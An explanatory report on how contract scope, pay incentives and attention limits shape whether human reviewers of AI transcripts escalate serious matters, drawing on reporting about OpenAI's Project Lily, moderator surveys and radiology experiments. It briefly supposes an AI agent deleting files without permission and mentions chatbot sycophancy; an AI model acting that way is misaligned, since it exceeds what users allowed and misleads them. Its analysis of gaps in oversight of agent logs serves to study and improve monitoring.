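# How contractual scope limits what human monitors of deployed AI will escalate

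## Who reads AI transcripts and what they are hired to look for

Companies that run AI systems pay people to read some of the exchanges between those systems and their users. Some of these readers are staff. Others work for outside firms or as freelancers, usually on one defined task, such as scoring a chatbot's reply or deciding whether a message breaks a rule. They may come across something serious that they weren't asked to look for, such as a user describing a plan to hurt someone, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) deleting files it had no permission to touch. Whether they escalate it depends on the reader and on the contract, instructions and software that define the reader's job.

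A *transcript* is the stored record of a conversation with an AI system or of an agent's actions. A *reviewer* is paid to read transcripts or other user content and to score, label or act on them. The *remit* is what the reviewer is instructed and authorized to look for. *Escalation* means passing a matter to someone with more authority or expertise, and an *out-of-scope flag* is a reviewer's report of something serious outside the remit.

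Project Lily is OpenAI's internal name for work in which contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed the project on the news site 404 Media in September 2026, drawing on leaked documents and real prompts. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors, and the material they read can include whole conversations. The project aims to improve the chatbot's answers, partly by making it less sycophantic (less eager to flatter and agree) and by stopping it from presenting itself as a person.

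*Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) describes the steps in OpenAI's guide for reviewers. The reviewer reads what the user wrote and briefly summarises what they seem to want. The reviewer then reads four candidate replies to the same prompt, highlights at least three passages in each, and explains why they work or fail. The guide's example of a failure is a string of emoji that doesn't suit the context. Finally, the reviewer scores each reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (could hardly be improved).

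Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI's Project Lily follow a *rubric*, a set of written scoring rules, nearly all of which concern the chatbot. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers check whether the reply answers the prompt and whether it contains "AI-speak", condescension, excess emoji or flattery. They do not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. The project is entirely separate from the safety teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. One reviewer called the job, which pays more than $50 an hour, "very rote" and complained that the rules keep changing and often conflict.

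A reviewer has to read a request with some care to summarise it. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) also describes a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. A Lily reviewer may therefore be well placed to see that something is wrong in a user's life, even though the scores don't record it.

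The accounts by Miranda, Tech Times UK and Constantin don't mention any way for reviewers to report something alarming that they read. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the accounts are short news pieces, mostly about privacy, and a reporter could easily leave out a line in a manual about urgent concerns.

### Three kinds of review work

Companies have people read AI transcripts to rate the quality of replies. They also have people review conversations for abuse by users, typically after software has flagged them, and someone may check an agent's log to see whether the agent behaved as it should. Each of these three jobs directs the reader's attention to something different. The documents contain much more information about who rates replies than about who checks agents' logs.

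Outsiders do some of the rating. OpenAI has the Lily contractors, and a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Meta also uses contractors to improve its training data. The spokesperson said Meta limits the personal information they see, though those on projects about personalising the AI may see some, with instructions on how to handle it. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does this for users who switch the setting on, and it removes account identifiers first. Constantin also notes that Google's Gemini includes a line saying humans review some saved chats. These accounts don't establish whether the reviewers at Anthropic and Google are employees.

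Several of these companies rely on a much larger freelance workforce. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, has more than 900,000 freelancers producing training data for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). Their tasks vary, and the figure does not measure how many read conversations with real users.

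The most reliable document on abuse review is OpenAI's list of sub-processors, the outside firms that handle its business customers' data. The June 2026 version names two companies that moderate content from ChatGPT Business and from the API, which other firms use to build on OpenAI's models. TaskUs works from the Philippines, and Accenture works from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. A third company, Cinder, supplies the platform for the work. OpenAI may share samples with them only after its own models have flagged the content, and they process it only to "assist OpenAI in its review", which suggests that OpenAI makes the final decisions itself.

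The list does not cover consumer ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page on consumer data gives four reasons staff or outside providers may open a ChatGPT user's content: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving the models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI adds that it may send selected portions to providers for "data annotation and safety purposes", but does not name the providers or specify which work they do and which its staff do.

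Anthropic may also outsource some of its safety work. *Nutun as Trust and Safety Subprocessor*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of companies' published terms, records the vendor Nutun on Anthropic's list of subprocessors, but the entry is labeled "low confidence" and its description of Nutun's work is inferred from context. Facebook's own researchers wrote in 2021 that the company contracted thousands of people to review posts, which is good evidence about an older kind of moderation but does not establish who reviews flagged conversations with Meta's chatbot.

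Checking agent logs is the least documented of the three. OpenAI lists no vendor for it, and the disclosures about Anthropic, Google and Meta described above do not cover it. Fragments of an agent's log could still reach an outside moderator, because OpenAI's customers build agents on the API and flagged API content can go to TaskUs or Accenture. The moderator would then be reviewing a suspected breach of OpenAI's usage policies by a customer. Checking whether the agent had exceeded its instructions would be outside that task, and might not be assigned to anyone.

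### How a remit narrows on its way to the reviewer

In a hypothetical case, a man asks ChatGPT to help him word a text message to his former wife, and earlier parts of the conversation suggest that he has been following her and means to hurt her. OpenAI, as the *client* (the AI or platform company whose transcripts are under review), has an obvious interest in knowing about him, but the job it gives the contractor who reads the conversation may not include looking for such threats.

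Escalation can first be left out in the contract with the *vendor*, the outside firm that employs or engages the reviewers, sometimes through a subcontractor. A client that buys review work has to specify something it can count, such as hours worked or replies rated. The Lily papers that reporters describe are manuals, Slack channels and transcripts, so the project's commercial terms remain unknown. Service-level targets and confidentiality agreements are standard in this line of work, however. A service-level target sets the longest time that items may wait for a decision, and a confidentiality agreement bars the vendor and its reviewers from disclosing what they read.

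The guidelines narrow the reviewer's task again by turning a purpose ("better answers") into a rubric. The *queue*, a stream of items of one kind that goes to a particular group of reviewers, narrows it further. The clearest description of how queues work comes from social media. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe the review system at Facebook, where they worked. A user's report or a classifier (software that sorts content into categories) creates a "job", which is labeled with the suspected violation, such as hate speech or nudity, before any reviewer sees it. Software places the job in a queue with similar ones and offers it only to reviewers with the matching skills. The reviewer can clear the content, take enforcement action, or pass the job to a different reviewer.

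The last option gives a reviewer on the hate-speech queue at least one way to move an item that belongs elsewhere. It works best when another team handles that kind of item. A suspected threat can go to reviewers who handle threats, but a worry that fits no category has no obvious destination.

Facebook did search for urgent cases, though by machine and ahead of the human reader. For some queues the researchers tested a priority score of the form

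p(t) = p_escalate + α · commit(t)

where p_escalate is a classifier's estimate of the chance that the job will need escalation, commit(t) grows with the time the job has already waited, and α sets the weight of waiting time. Raising α brought more jobs in on time and made the escalated ones wait longer. So the service-level target and the urgent case compete for the same minutes, and a manager has to choose the exchange rate. An urgent matter that the classifier has not learned to recognise gets no priority under any choice of α.

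Reviewers may have little spare time. In one simulated reassignment of a queue, the workload for 1,660 hours of reviewer time rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653, and the average wait rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. These figures are simulated for social media in 2021 and shouldn't be applied to Project Lily, but the mechanism is general. When a team is almost fully occupied, a small amount of extra work, such as ten minutes spent writing up a worry about somebody's former wife, lengthens the wait disproportionately.

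The software in which the reviewer reads and answers can make those ten minutes visible. Makhijani and colleagues mention the absence of mouse and keyboard activity as a rough measure of inactive time, which would count a person who stops to think about a disturbing passage as idle. Bot Mutiny reports that complaints filed by the privacy group noyb in October 2026 allege much closer tracking on Outlier, with up to 19 trackers and a record of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

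Last comes the *quality score*, the measured share of a reviewer's decisions that match an auditor's or the agreed answer. A good score on a Lily-style task would mean agreeing with others about the four replies to the man's request. An out-of-scope flag about the man himself has no agreed answer to match, so it cannot raise the score, and if it slows the reviewer down it may count against them on speed. (Whether OpenAI grades Lily reviewers this way is not public.)

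Companies have decent reasons to keep these jobs narrow. People who apply the same few criteria produce more consistent ratings, and narrow access protects users. OpenAI commits to sharing the minimum content necessary with its providers and limiting access to those who need to know. Inviting several hundred contractors to look for anything that troubles them would be hard to reconcile with that commitment. A wider remit would also require contractors to judge the users as well as the chatbot. Users already object to the narrower review. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading people about "strangers" at other companies who review millions of conversations.

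### Five steps from transcript to action

Five things have to happen before the invented man's conversation can lead to any help for his former wife. The transcript has to reach a reviewer, who has to notice the threat, decide that it should be reported, and report it. Then someone with authority has to act, perhaps by looking into the account or by making a *referral*, in which the company reports the user to the police or another outside authority under whatever threshold it has set.

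If any step fails, the chain ends there, so the chance of success is a product:

P(action) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, so the formula holds exactly even if the steps are not independent. The table below follows 1,000 conversations like the man's. **Every probability in it is invented** to show the arithmetic.

| Step | What can go wrong | Invented probability | Conversations left |
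|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a reviewer | No classifier flags it, and no rating project samples it | 0.10 | 100 |
| Reviewer notices | The reviewer skims the early lines to get to the replies | 0.80 | 80 |
| Judges it reportable | "The safety team handles that" | 0.50 | 40 |
| Reports it | No button, no time, or fear of trouble | 0.50 | 20 |
| Someone acts | The report lands with a project manager who only handles ratings | 0.60 | 12 |

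Twelve of the 1,000 conversations lead to action. A person reads 100 of them, and 88 of those lead to no action, even though reviewers notice four in five threats and no human step in the table looks hopeless.

Which conversations a reviewer sees depends on the kind of review. In OpenAI's business products, a moderation vendor sees only samples of what the models have flagged, so it never sees what they miss. Rating work excludes temporary chats and users who have opted out of model improvement, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that a conversation must first look dangerous to be included. Raters may therefore be among the few people who read conversations that the safety classifiers did not flag, which would make their reports of problems outside their assigned task unusually valuable.

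Lily reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details before they read anything. Before anyone could act on a reviewer's flag, OpenAI would have to link the text back to an account, and it is unclear from the reporting on Lily whether it can.

No published study appears to measure how often contractors who read AI transcripts notice or report serious matters outside their remit, so the evidence on both is indirect and comes mostly from related kinds of work or from single cases.

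The arithmetic is still useful for comparing remedies. Perfect noticing would raise the total only from twelve to fifteen, because the noticing rate was already 80 percent. If every reviewer who judged a threat reportable reported it, the total would double to 24. But improving one step can worsen another. If the push for more reporting brought in so many harmless flags that the people receiving them acted on 30 percent of the real threats instead of 60, the total would fall back to twelve.

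Reviewers on the same project share a guide that shapes what they consider reportable, which limits how much adding readers helps. On the invented figures, one reader flags 20 of the 100 conversations that reach a person, and three readers who decided independently would together flag about 49. If all three instead consider the same half of the threats outside their job, they flag about 39, and adding more readers with the same guide cannot raise the figure above 50.

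## Pay, targets and turnover: economic theory and survey findings

On many projects, reviewers earn money by scoring, and they can't score while they write up a threat. In a standard economic analysis of this kind of conflict, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker with several duties whose employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a schoolteacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

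### How a bonus for one task draws effort from another

Applied to review work, the model has a reviewer who divides effort between scoring replies, t₁, and looking out for anything else serious and reporting it, t₂. The employer can count scored items, but it has no record of the threats that a reviewer read past. The count is x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and the reviewer's pay is

w = αx + β

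Here β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus per unit of counted work. The reviewer's cost of effort, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so an hour of attention is equally tiring on either task.

An extra unit of effort therefore earns the reviewer α if spent on scoring and nothing if spent on looking out, and it is equally tiring either way. As long as α is above zero, the reviewer does best by putting all their effort into scoring.

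Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people don't mind working up to a point. Suppose the burden of the work to the reviewer is C = ½(T − 6)², where T is the day's total hours of real attention (an invented function that fits their assumptions). On a fixed wage, the reviewer gives six hours and doesn't care how they are divided, so the employer can get five and a half hours of scoring and half an hour of looking out. If the employer adds a bonus worth 2 for each hour of scoring, the reviewer keeps working until the added burden of one more hour equals the bonus, which happens at T − 6 = 2, or eight hours. All eight go to scoring, which gains two and a half hours, and the half hour of looking out is lost.

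Social media moderators described something similar in *The People Behind the Screens*, a report by the international trade union federation UNI Global Union. They said some platforms offer a tool that blurs disturbing images to protect moderators, but they often leave it off because they can't see enough detail through the blur and their performance scores drop. Moderators who give up protection for their own health to keep their scores up might also neglect a stranger's safety for the same reason.

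When the unmeasured part of a job is essential, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract contains no bonus at all, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In less extreme cases the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values, to whoever sets the pay, of a little more scoring and a little more looking out. C₁₂ is the extra strain that effort on one task adds to the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring by itself. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the worker dislikes risk (r) or the count is unreliable (σ²). The numerator matters more here. If B₁ is 10 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the numerator falls from 8 to zero as the value of looking out (B₂) rises from 4 to 20.

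So a strong bonus for speed can be rational for a firm that gains little from out-of-scope flags. A vendor paid for scored items may be such a firm, even if its client would want to hear about threats. But the client may have helped shape these incentives, since UNI Global Union found that technology companies largely determine the performance metrics, even where a vendor holds the contract.

C₁₂ can also be negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. A reviewer who reads a conversation closely to score it has already done most of what noticing a threat requires, so a bonus for careful scoring might improve noticing. But writing the report still takes time away from scoring. On this reasoning, pay tied to measured performance should harm reporting more than noticing, unless the measure is speed, which harms both.

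Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that strong bonuses suit independent contractors because contractors own the assets they work with and bear the losses from neglecting them. A franchisee who lets a restaurant run down, for example, loses money. A freelance reviewer is paid like a contractor but has no ownership stake, and so loses nothing when a missed threat harms the victim and perhaps the client's reputation.

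The theory is compatible with narrow jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and make each task one person's responsibility. OpenAI's separation of the Project Lily raters from its safety teams fits that advice quite well, but when only the raters read a conversation, nobody is responsible for the tasks that are harder to measure.

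### When a flag is worth the worker's while

The multitask model treats looking out as a steady effort, but a reviewer usually faces a single decision about a single transcript. For someone who weighs costs against benefits, a flag is worth making when

c + pV > L + qK

The reviewer's own concern, c, is the value they place on having spoken up, whatever happens next. The chance that someone acts is p, and V is the value of that action to the reviewer. On the downside, L is the pay lost to the time spent, q is the chance of a penalty, and K is the loss that penalty would cause.

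*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median week of 29 paid hours. At those medians, four weeks without work would cost a worker $1,740. Spending ten minutes on a flag would cost a piece-rate worker who earns $15 an hour $2.50, while an hourly worker would lose no pay.

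The other numbers are invented. The passage is worrying but could easily be fiction, so the reviewer values having spoken up at $3 and having somebody check at $20. The chance of action is 10 percent and the chance of losing four weeks' work is 0.2 percent, except where the table changes one of them.

| Reviewer | Gain from flagging | Pay lost | Expected penalty | Flags it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
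| Piece rate | $5.00 | $2.50 | $3.48 | No |
| Hourly | $5.00 | $0 | $3.48 | Yes |
| Hourly, 0.3% chance of penalty | $5.00 | $0 | $5.22 | No |
| Piece rate, 20% chance of action | $7.00 | $2.50 | $3.48 | Yes |

In the top two rows, the pay basis decides whether the worker escalates, but only narrowly. The hourly worker would not escalate if the chance of a month without work were 0.1 percentage points higher, and the piece-rate worker would escalate if somebody were more likely to act.

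The example depends on the passage being ambiguous. If the reviewer thinks a real woman is in danger and values help for her at $2,000, then pV alone is $200, far more than any cost in the table. Lost minutes could plausibly explain why a reviewer lets a doubtful case go, but they are a poor explanation for silence about a clear and serious one. In that case, the reviewer more likely didn't take it in, thought another team was handling it, or believed that nobody would act.

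Hourly pay can in effect become piece-rate pay. A worker at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that reviewers were allowed five minutes per video and that anyone who took ten was paid for five. A former worker on the Outlier platform described tasks that expire after an hour and then pay nothing, so a worker who spends ten minutes on a flag near the end could lose the whole hour's pay. Bonuses with a threshold work in a similar way, because a moderator just above the day's target may lose the bonus by stopping for ten minutes, while one well above it loses nothing.

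### What the surveys measured

Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on a human rights organisation's interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, the interviews took place from August to October 2024, and 42 interviewees worked at vendors for Meta, 24 at vendors for ByteDance and 17 at vendors for OpenAI. UNI Global Union's respondents were also moderators. AWU-CWA and TechEquity covered a broader group, which is closest to Project Lily because it includes search raters and people who evaluate chatbots. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a small survey in Kenya, conducted with a local association of data labellers.

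| Source | Sample | Pay | Time and targets | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equidem | 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines | Bonuses up to 70% of pay | 7–12 seconds a case, 700–1,000 cases a shift | Short contracts, or none |
| UNI Global Union | 206 surveyed, over 40 interviewed in six countries | Bonuses up to 50% of pay | One moderator's daily target more than doubled in a year | Dismissals after attempts to unionise |
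| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 surveyed in the US, 15 of them interviewed | Median $15 an hour | 69% work to an estimated time per task | Median of one year with the employer; 31% report a suspension |
| WageIndicator | 57 workers in Kenya | Roughly $200 a month | Some men worked 229 paid hours in a month; women averaged 20 unpaid hours a month | Nine in ten worry about their future |

If flagging a case takes ten minutes, a moderator who spends 12 seconds on each case reviews 50 fewer cases, or 5 to 7 percent of the shift's total, which is a lot for someone whose bonus depends on the count. Both the seconds and the number of cases come from a moderator in Colombia, whom an Equidem investigator quotes in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025). The figures need some caution because 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take three hours and twenty minutes, which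 doesn't fill a normal shift. There may be gaps between cases or other duties, or the numbers may be rough.

Accuracy targets are harder to compare. A worker in Texas at the vendor GlobalLogic told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company expected 97 percent accuracy, though the instructions didn't cover many of the replies raters saw. A moderator in Colombia complained to UNI Global Union that the quality standard changes every month. Only 14 percent of the American respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear. Someone who doesn't know what counts against them can't estimate q, and may assume the worst.

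Workers do face penalties, though no one has linked them to flagging. Of the American workers who reported a suspension, 88 percent were not paid during it. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) describes a practice in Nairobi called "the bench", in which moderators wait on call without pay, sometimes for months. Workers there said that automated scores influence bonuses, shifts and contract renewals.

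The published findings don't cover how often reviewers report dangers they come across in the material, or whether they feel able to. The closest figure is that more than 60 percent of the American workers with time estimates "escalate or skip" tasks at least occasionally because the time is too short, and a third do so every week. This suggests that they have some way to pass a task on, but they were using it for work they couldn't finish, and the figure doesn't separate escalating from skipping.

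The surveys don't give a percentage for fear of reprisal either, only individual accounts. A worker in Texas with post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, felt unable to complain about distressing material because "I could be let go at any moment." The same fear probably discourages reports about users too, but a company might welcome a warning about a dangerous customer and still resent a complaint about working conditions.

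None of these samples was random. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. Their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* listed on its opening page the aim of supporting organisations "working to build worker power", among others. People with grievances had more reason to answer. UNI Global Union doesn't explain how it found its 206 moderators, and AlgorithmWatch, which recruited through Telegram and WhatsApp groups, doesn't give a sample size. WageIndicator says it ran its survey during mass layoffs, after Meta ended its contract with the Nairobi vendor Sama. This timing probably raised the share of respondents worried about their jobs.

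A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and one of 57 about 13. Self-selection adds an error of unknown size. It probably makes pay and targets look worse than average, but it may make workers look more willing to speak up than average, since those who answer a union's questionnaire are likely to be less timid than those who don't.

The companies, which have their own interest in the matter, dispute some of this. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's page on *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) summarises their replies. OpenAI said it had investigated Equidem's claims and found no evidence for them. Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, pointed to a 24-hour anonymous hotline. A hotline could lower q considerably, but it is unclear from the summary whether workers may use it to report what they read in a task. A Kenyan data labeller told Equidem that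 the supervisor was the only person to take a dispute to.

### Whether low pay is the cause

Project Lily does not fit easily with the view that low pay explains silence. Its reviewers reportedly earn more than $50 an hour, over three times the American survey's median, but their task is as narrow as any in the survey.

If the reviewers are paid by the hour, with no unpaid overruns, L is close to zero. In the multitask model, people on a fixed wage are content to divide their effort as the employer asks. OpenAI asks for ratings, and the published accounts of the guide describe no other request. Hourly pay would then remove one deterrent to flagging without giving reviewers a reason to flag. The reviewers don't seem indifferent to the people whose prompts they read. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their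 conversations.

Higher pay can make a flag less likely, because it raises the cost of losing the job. At $50 an hour and the same 29 hours a week, four weeks without work would cost $5,800. A 0.2 percent chance of that loss has an expected cost of $11.60, more than twice the $5 gain in the example. But well-paid people may also put a higher dollar value on a clear conscience. If the gain rises in proportion to the wage, it comes to $16.67 and the reviewer flags the passage, as the hourly worker on $15 does. Higher pay could therefore make a flag more likely, less likely, or have no effect.

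Poverty may matter more than the wage itself. A quarter of the American respondents relied on public assistance, and 45 percent had no other job. Losing $1,740 is much worse for a person with no savings. A fair test of the low-pay explanation would compare reviewers with the same remit and reporting channel but different wages. The surveys don't allow that comparison, and Project Lily is a single case with no published flagging rate, so it shows only that well-paid reviewers can also have a narrow task.

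### Turnover cuts both ways

Short contracts are common in this work. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German government on data workers in Africa and Asia, describes short-term and "micro" contracts, and many workers with no written terms. It relies on consultations and existing research and doesn't estimate how many people work under each arrangement. In Kenya, the data labellers' association considers it progress that the vendor CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects.

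None of the surveys measures how quickly people leave. The American median of one year is the time current workers have spent with their employer so far. In a fast-growing industry, that number would be low even if hardly anyone quit, because many people would have only just started.

In the flagging condition, a worker who is leaving soon has less to lose. If the piece-rate reviewer from the example has two weeks left and no wish to stay, dismissal could cost them at most $870, and the expected penalty falls from $3.48 to $1.74. Adding the $2.50 in lost pay brings the total cost to $4.24, which is less than the $5 gain, so the reviewer now speaks up instead of keeping quiet.

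The same reviewer may not know who handles threats, or which odd-looking requests are harmless. If that halves the chance of action to 5 percent, the gain drops to $4 and the flag is no longer worth making. Experience would help, but reviewers learn whether flags get results only by making some and hearing what happened. If a company takes four months to look into an account, a reviewer on a three-month contract will leave before hearing the outcome, and the next reviewer will start with no better idea of whether anyone acts on flags.

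A reviewer near the end of a contract also has more to lose if they hope to stay. Suppose the reviewer with two weeks left is hoping for another three months and would otherwise have no work. At the American median wage and hours, losing the renewal would cost them a further $5,655. The expected penalty would then be about $13, nearly four times the figure in the original example.

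## Experiments on what people miss when their task is narrow

A reviewer has to notice a problem before deciding whether it is worth flagging. People who concentrate on one thing often fail to see another in plain view, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known demonstration, viewers of a short film count how often the players in white pass a ball, and about half of them don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Under the strict definition that Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) give in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, the object must be fully visible, the viewer must not expect it, and the viewer must be able to do the assigned task without noticing it. A threat in a conversation comes close to meeting these conditions when a contractor is reading only to score the chatbot's replies.

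### A breast tumour in a lung scan

The closest known test of whether narrow instructions make experts miss serious things comes from radiology. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, to click on every lung nodule (a small growth that may be cancer) at least 3 millimetres across in a series of chest CT scans. Each radiologist read a practice scan and six others. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, about 30 times as wide as the smallest nodules. The instructions didn't mention either abnormality.

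After the last scan, the researchers asked each radiologist whether it had seemed different, whether they had noticed any other medically relevant findings, and finally whether it showed signs of breast cancer or lymphadenopathy. Two-thirds of the radiologists had missed the breast mass.

Experience made no detectable difference to whether radiologists noticed the mass. Those who missed it had an average of 12.1 years of experience, and those who saw it had 12.8. The two groups also found nearly the same share of the nodules, 58 and 60 percent, so a manager who graded them on nodules could not have told which radiologists had missed the mass.

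To check that the abnormalities were easy to see, Williams and colleagues then gave 30 other radiologists the same scan, a normal one, and a list of conditions to tick.

| | Nodule search | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50 | 30 |
| Task | Click on every lung nodule | Tick any of five listed abnormalities, or "no major findings" |
| Setting | Laboratory, seven scans | Online, two scans |
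| Missed the breast mass | 33 (66%) | 1 (3%) |
| Missed the lymphadenopathy | 15 (30%) | 3 (10%) |

The checklist included "a breast mass", so the comparison is not simply between a narrow remit and a broad one. The checklist was closer to asking a reviewer "Does the user threaten anyone?" than to asking for anything worrying, and an open request might work much less well. Hults and colleagues left the checklist study out of their review of inattentional blindness because its participants knew what to look for. The two groups were also separate samples using different screens, and the first had already spent several scans clicking on nodules. Those differences could explain part of the fall from 66 percent to 3, but hardly all of it. The results are good evidence that experts see more of what someone asks them about, but weak evidence about the effect of an open invitation.

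The checklist may also have led to false positives. Fourteen of the 30 radiologists ticked pneumonia, which isn't in the paper's description of the scan. But nobody ticked a breast mass or lymphadenopathy for the normal scan.

Even the 17 radiologists who noticed the mass while searching for nodules might not have reported it. When asked directly about breast cancer, they said they had noticed the mass, but two of them had earlier said they noticed no other medically relevant findings.

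In an earlier experiment, *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into a lung scan. Of 24 radiologists searching for nodules, 20 missed the gorilla. Hults and colleagues note that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. A record that a reviewer scrolled past a passage, or even looked at it, therefore doesn't establish that they took it in.

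Hults and colleagues also describe a study in which Hughes-Hallett's team showed 73 surgeons and surgical trainees the same video of an operation. Someone had left a swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. Of the 39 participants who had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 noticed the swab (8 percent), compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched (47 percent). About 90 percent of both groups noticed the suture. The counting task thus reduced detection at the edge of the scene, which fits the radiology result, since the breast mass lay outside the chest wall and the swollen nodes inside it. But more than half of those who simply watched also missed the swab, even though they had no other task.

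One experiment provides contrary evidence. Researchers told radiologists that the patients were either liver or kidney donors, which gave them a reason to concentrate on one organ, but asked them to report any region that concerned them. The radiologists found 44 percent of the abnormalities on average, with no significant difference between the two organs. A narrow focus may do less harm when the instructions also ask for everything else. However, the groups had only 18 and 19 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and the radiologists still missed more than half of the abnormalities despite the open request.

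### Rare targets in a long queue

People also miss things they are looking for, and do so more often when those things are rare. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, detection fell from about 93 percent to 70 percent when the share of displays containing a target dropped from 50 percent to 1 percent.

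The effect also appears in people doing their ordinary jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1 percent of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed during their regular work.

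The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but the radiologists did worse when they believed real patients depended on them, so low motivation is an unlikely explanation. Evans and colleagues attribute the effect to people ending their search sooner and becoming less willing to call an ambiguous case positive.

This caution is often sensible. Suppose that 10,000 mammograms contain 30 cancers, which is roughly the normal rate. At the clinic's error rates, radiologists would miss nine cancers and raise 1,994 false alarms. At the laboratory rates, they would miss three or four cancers and raise 2,692 false alarms. Caution would therefore lead them to miss about five more cancers but raise about 700 fewer false alarms, although the difference in false alarms in the study wasn't statistically significant. A reviewer who has read several hundred lurid passages that turned out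 to be fiction has similar grounds for doubting the next one.

So adding threats to a rubric would help with inattentional blindness but not with the low-prevalence effect. In the checklist study, one of the two scans contained the tumour, a far higher rate than any reviewer is likely to meet. Reviewers may do especially badly with a long list of rare dangers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, even though every item was on the list.

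Extra pay for rare targets seems to help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a larger reward for rare targets improved people's speed and accuracy in finding them, but prevalence affected performance more than reward did. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other changes, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that raised detection was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, and this also produced more false alarms.

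*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, describes an experiment in which rarity did not increase misses, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. If so, rarity should matter less for an explicit death threat than for a hint spread over several messages.

### What a narrow task does well

A narrow task can greatly improve detection of its target. Hults and colleagues cite a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read found the lesions in 39 patients (65 percent). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (93 percent).

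Williams and colleagues likewise warn against using their results as a reason to withhold a patient's history from radiologists, because many studies have found that the history helps radiologists detect the abnormalities it points to.

If a safety team's main worry is threats of violence, people who read only for threats will probably find more of them than people who read for anything troubling, but will find fewer other problems. In another case that Hults and colleagues cite, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who were checking for a melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object. A client that narrows the monitors' task gains accuracy on the risks it has thought of but is less likely to hear about others. The experiments cannot show whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it depends on how much harm the unlisted risks cause.

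### From scans to transcripts

An experiment by Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), reported in *Don't blink*, best connects the research on images to text. They gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the sentence was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75 percent noticed it. For the others, it described a normal eye examination in the middle of a passage about bones, and 22 percent noticed it.

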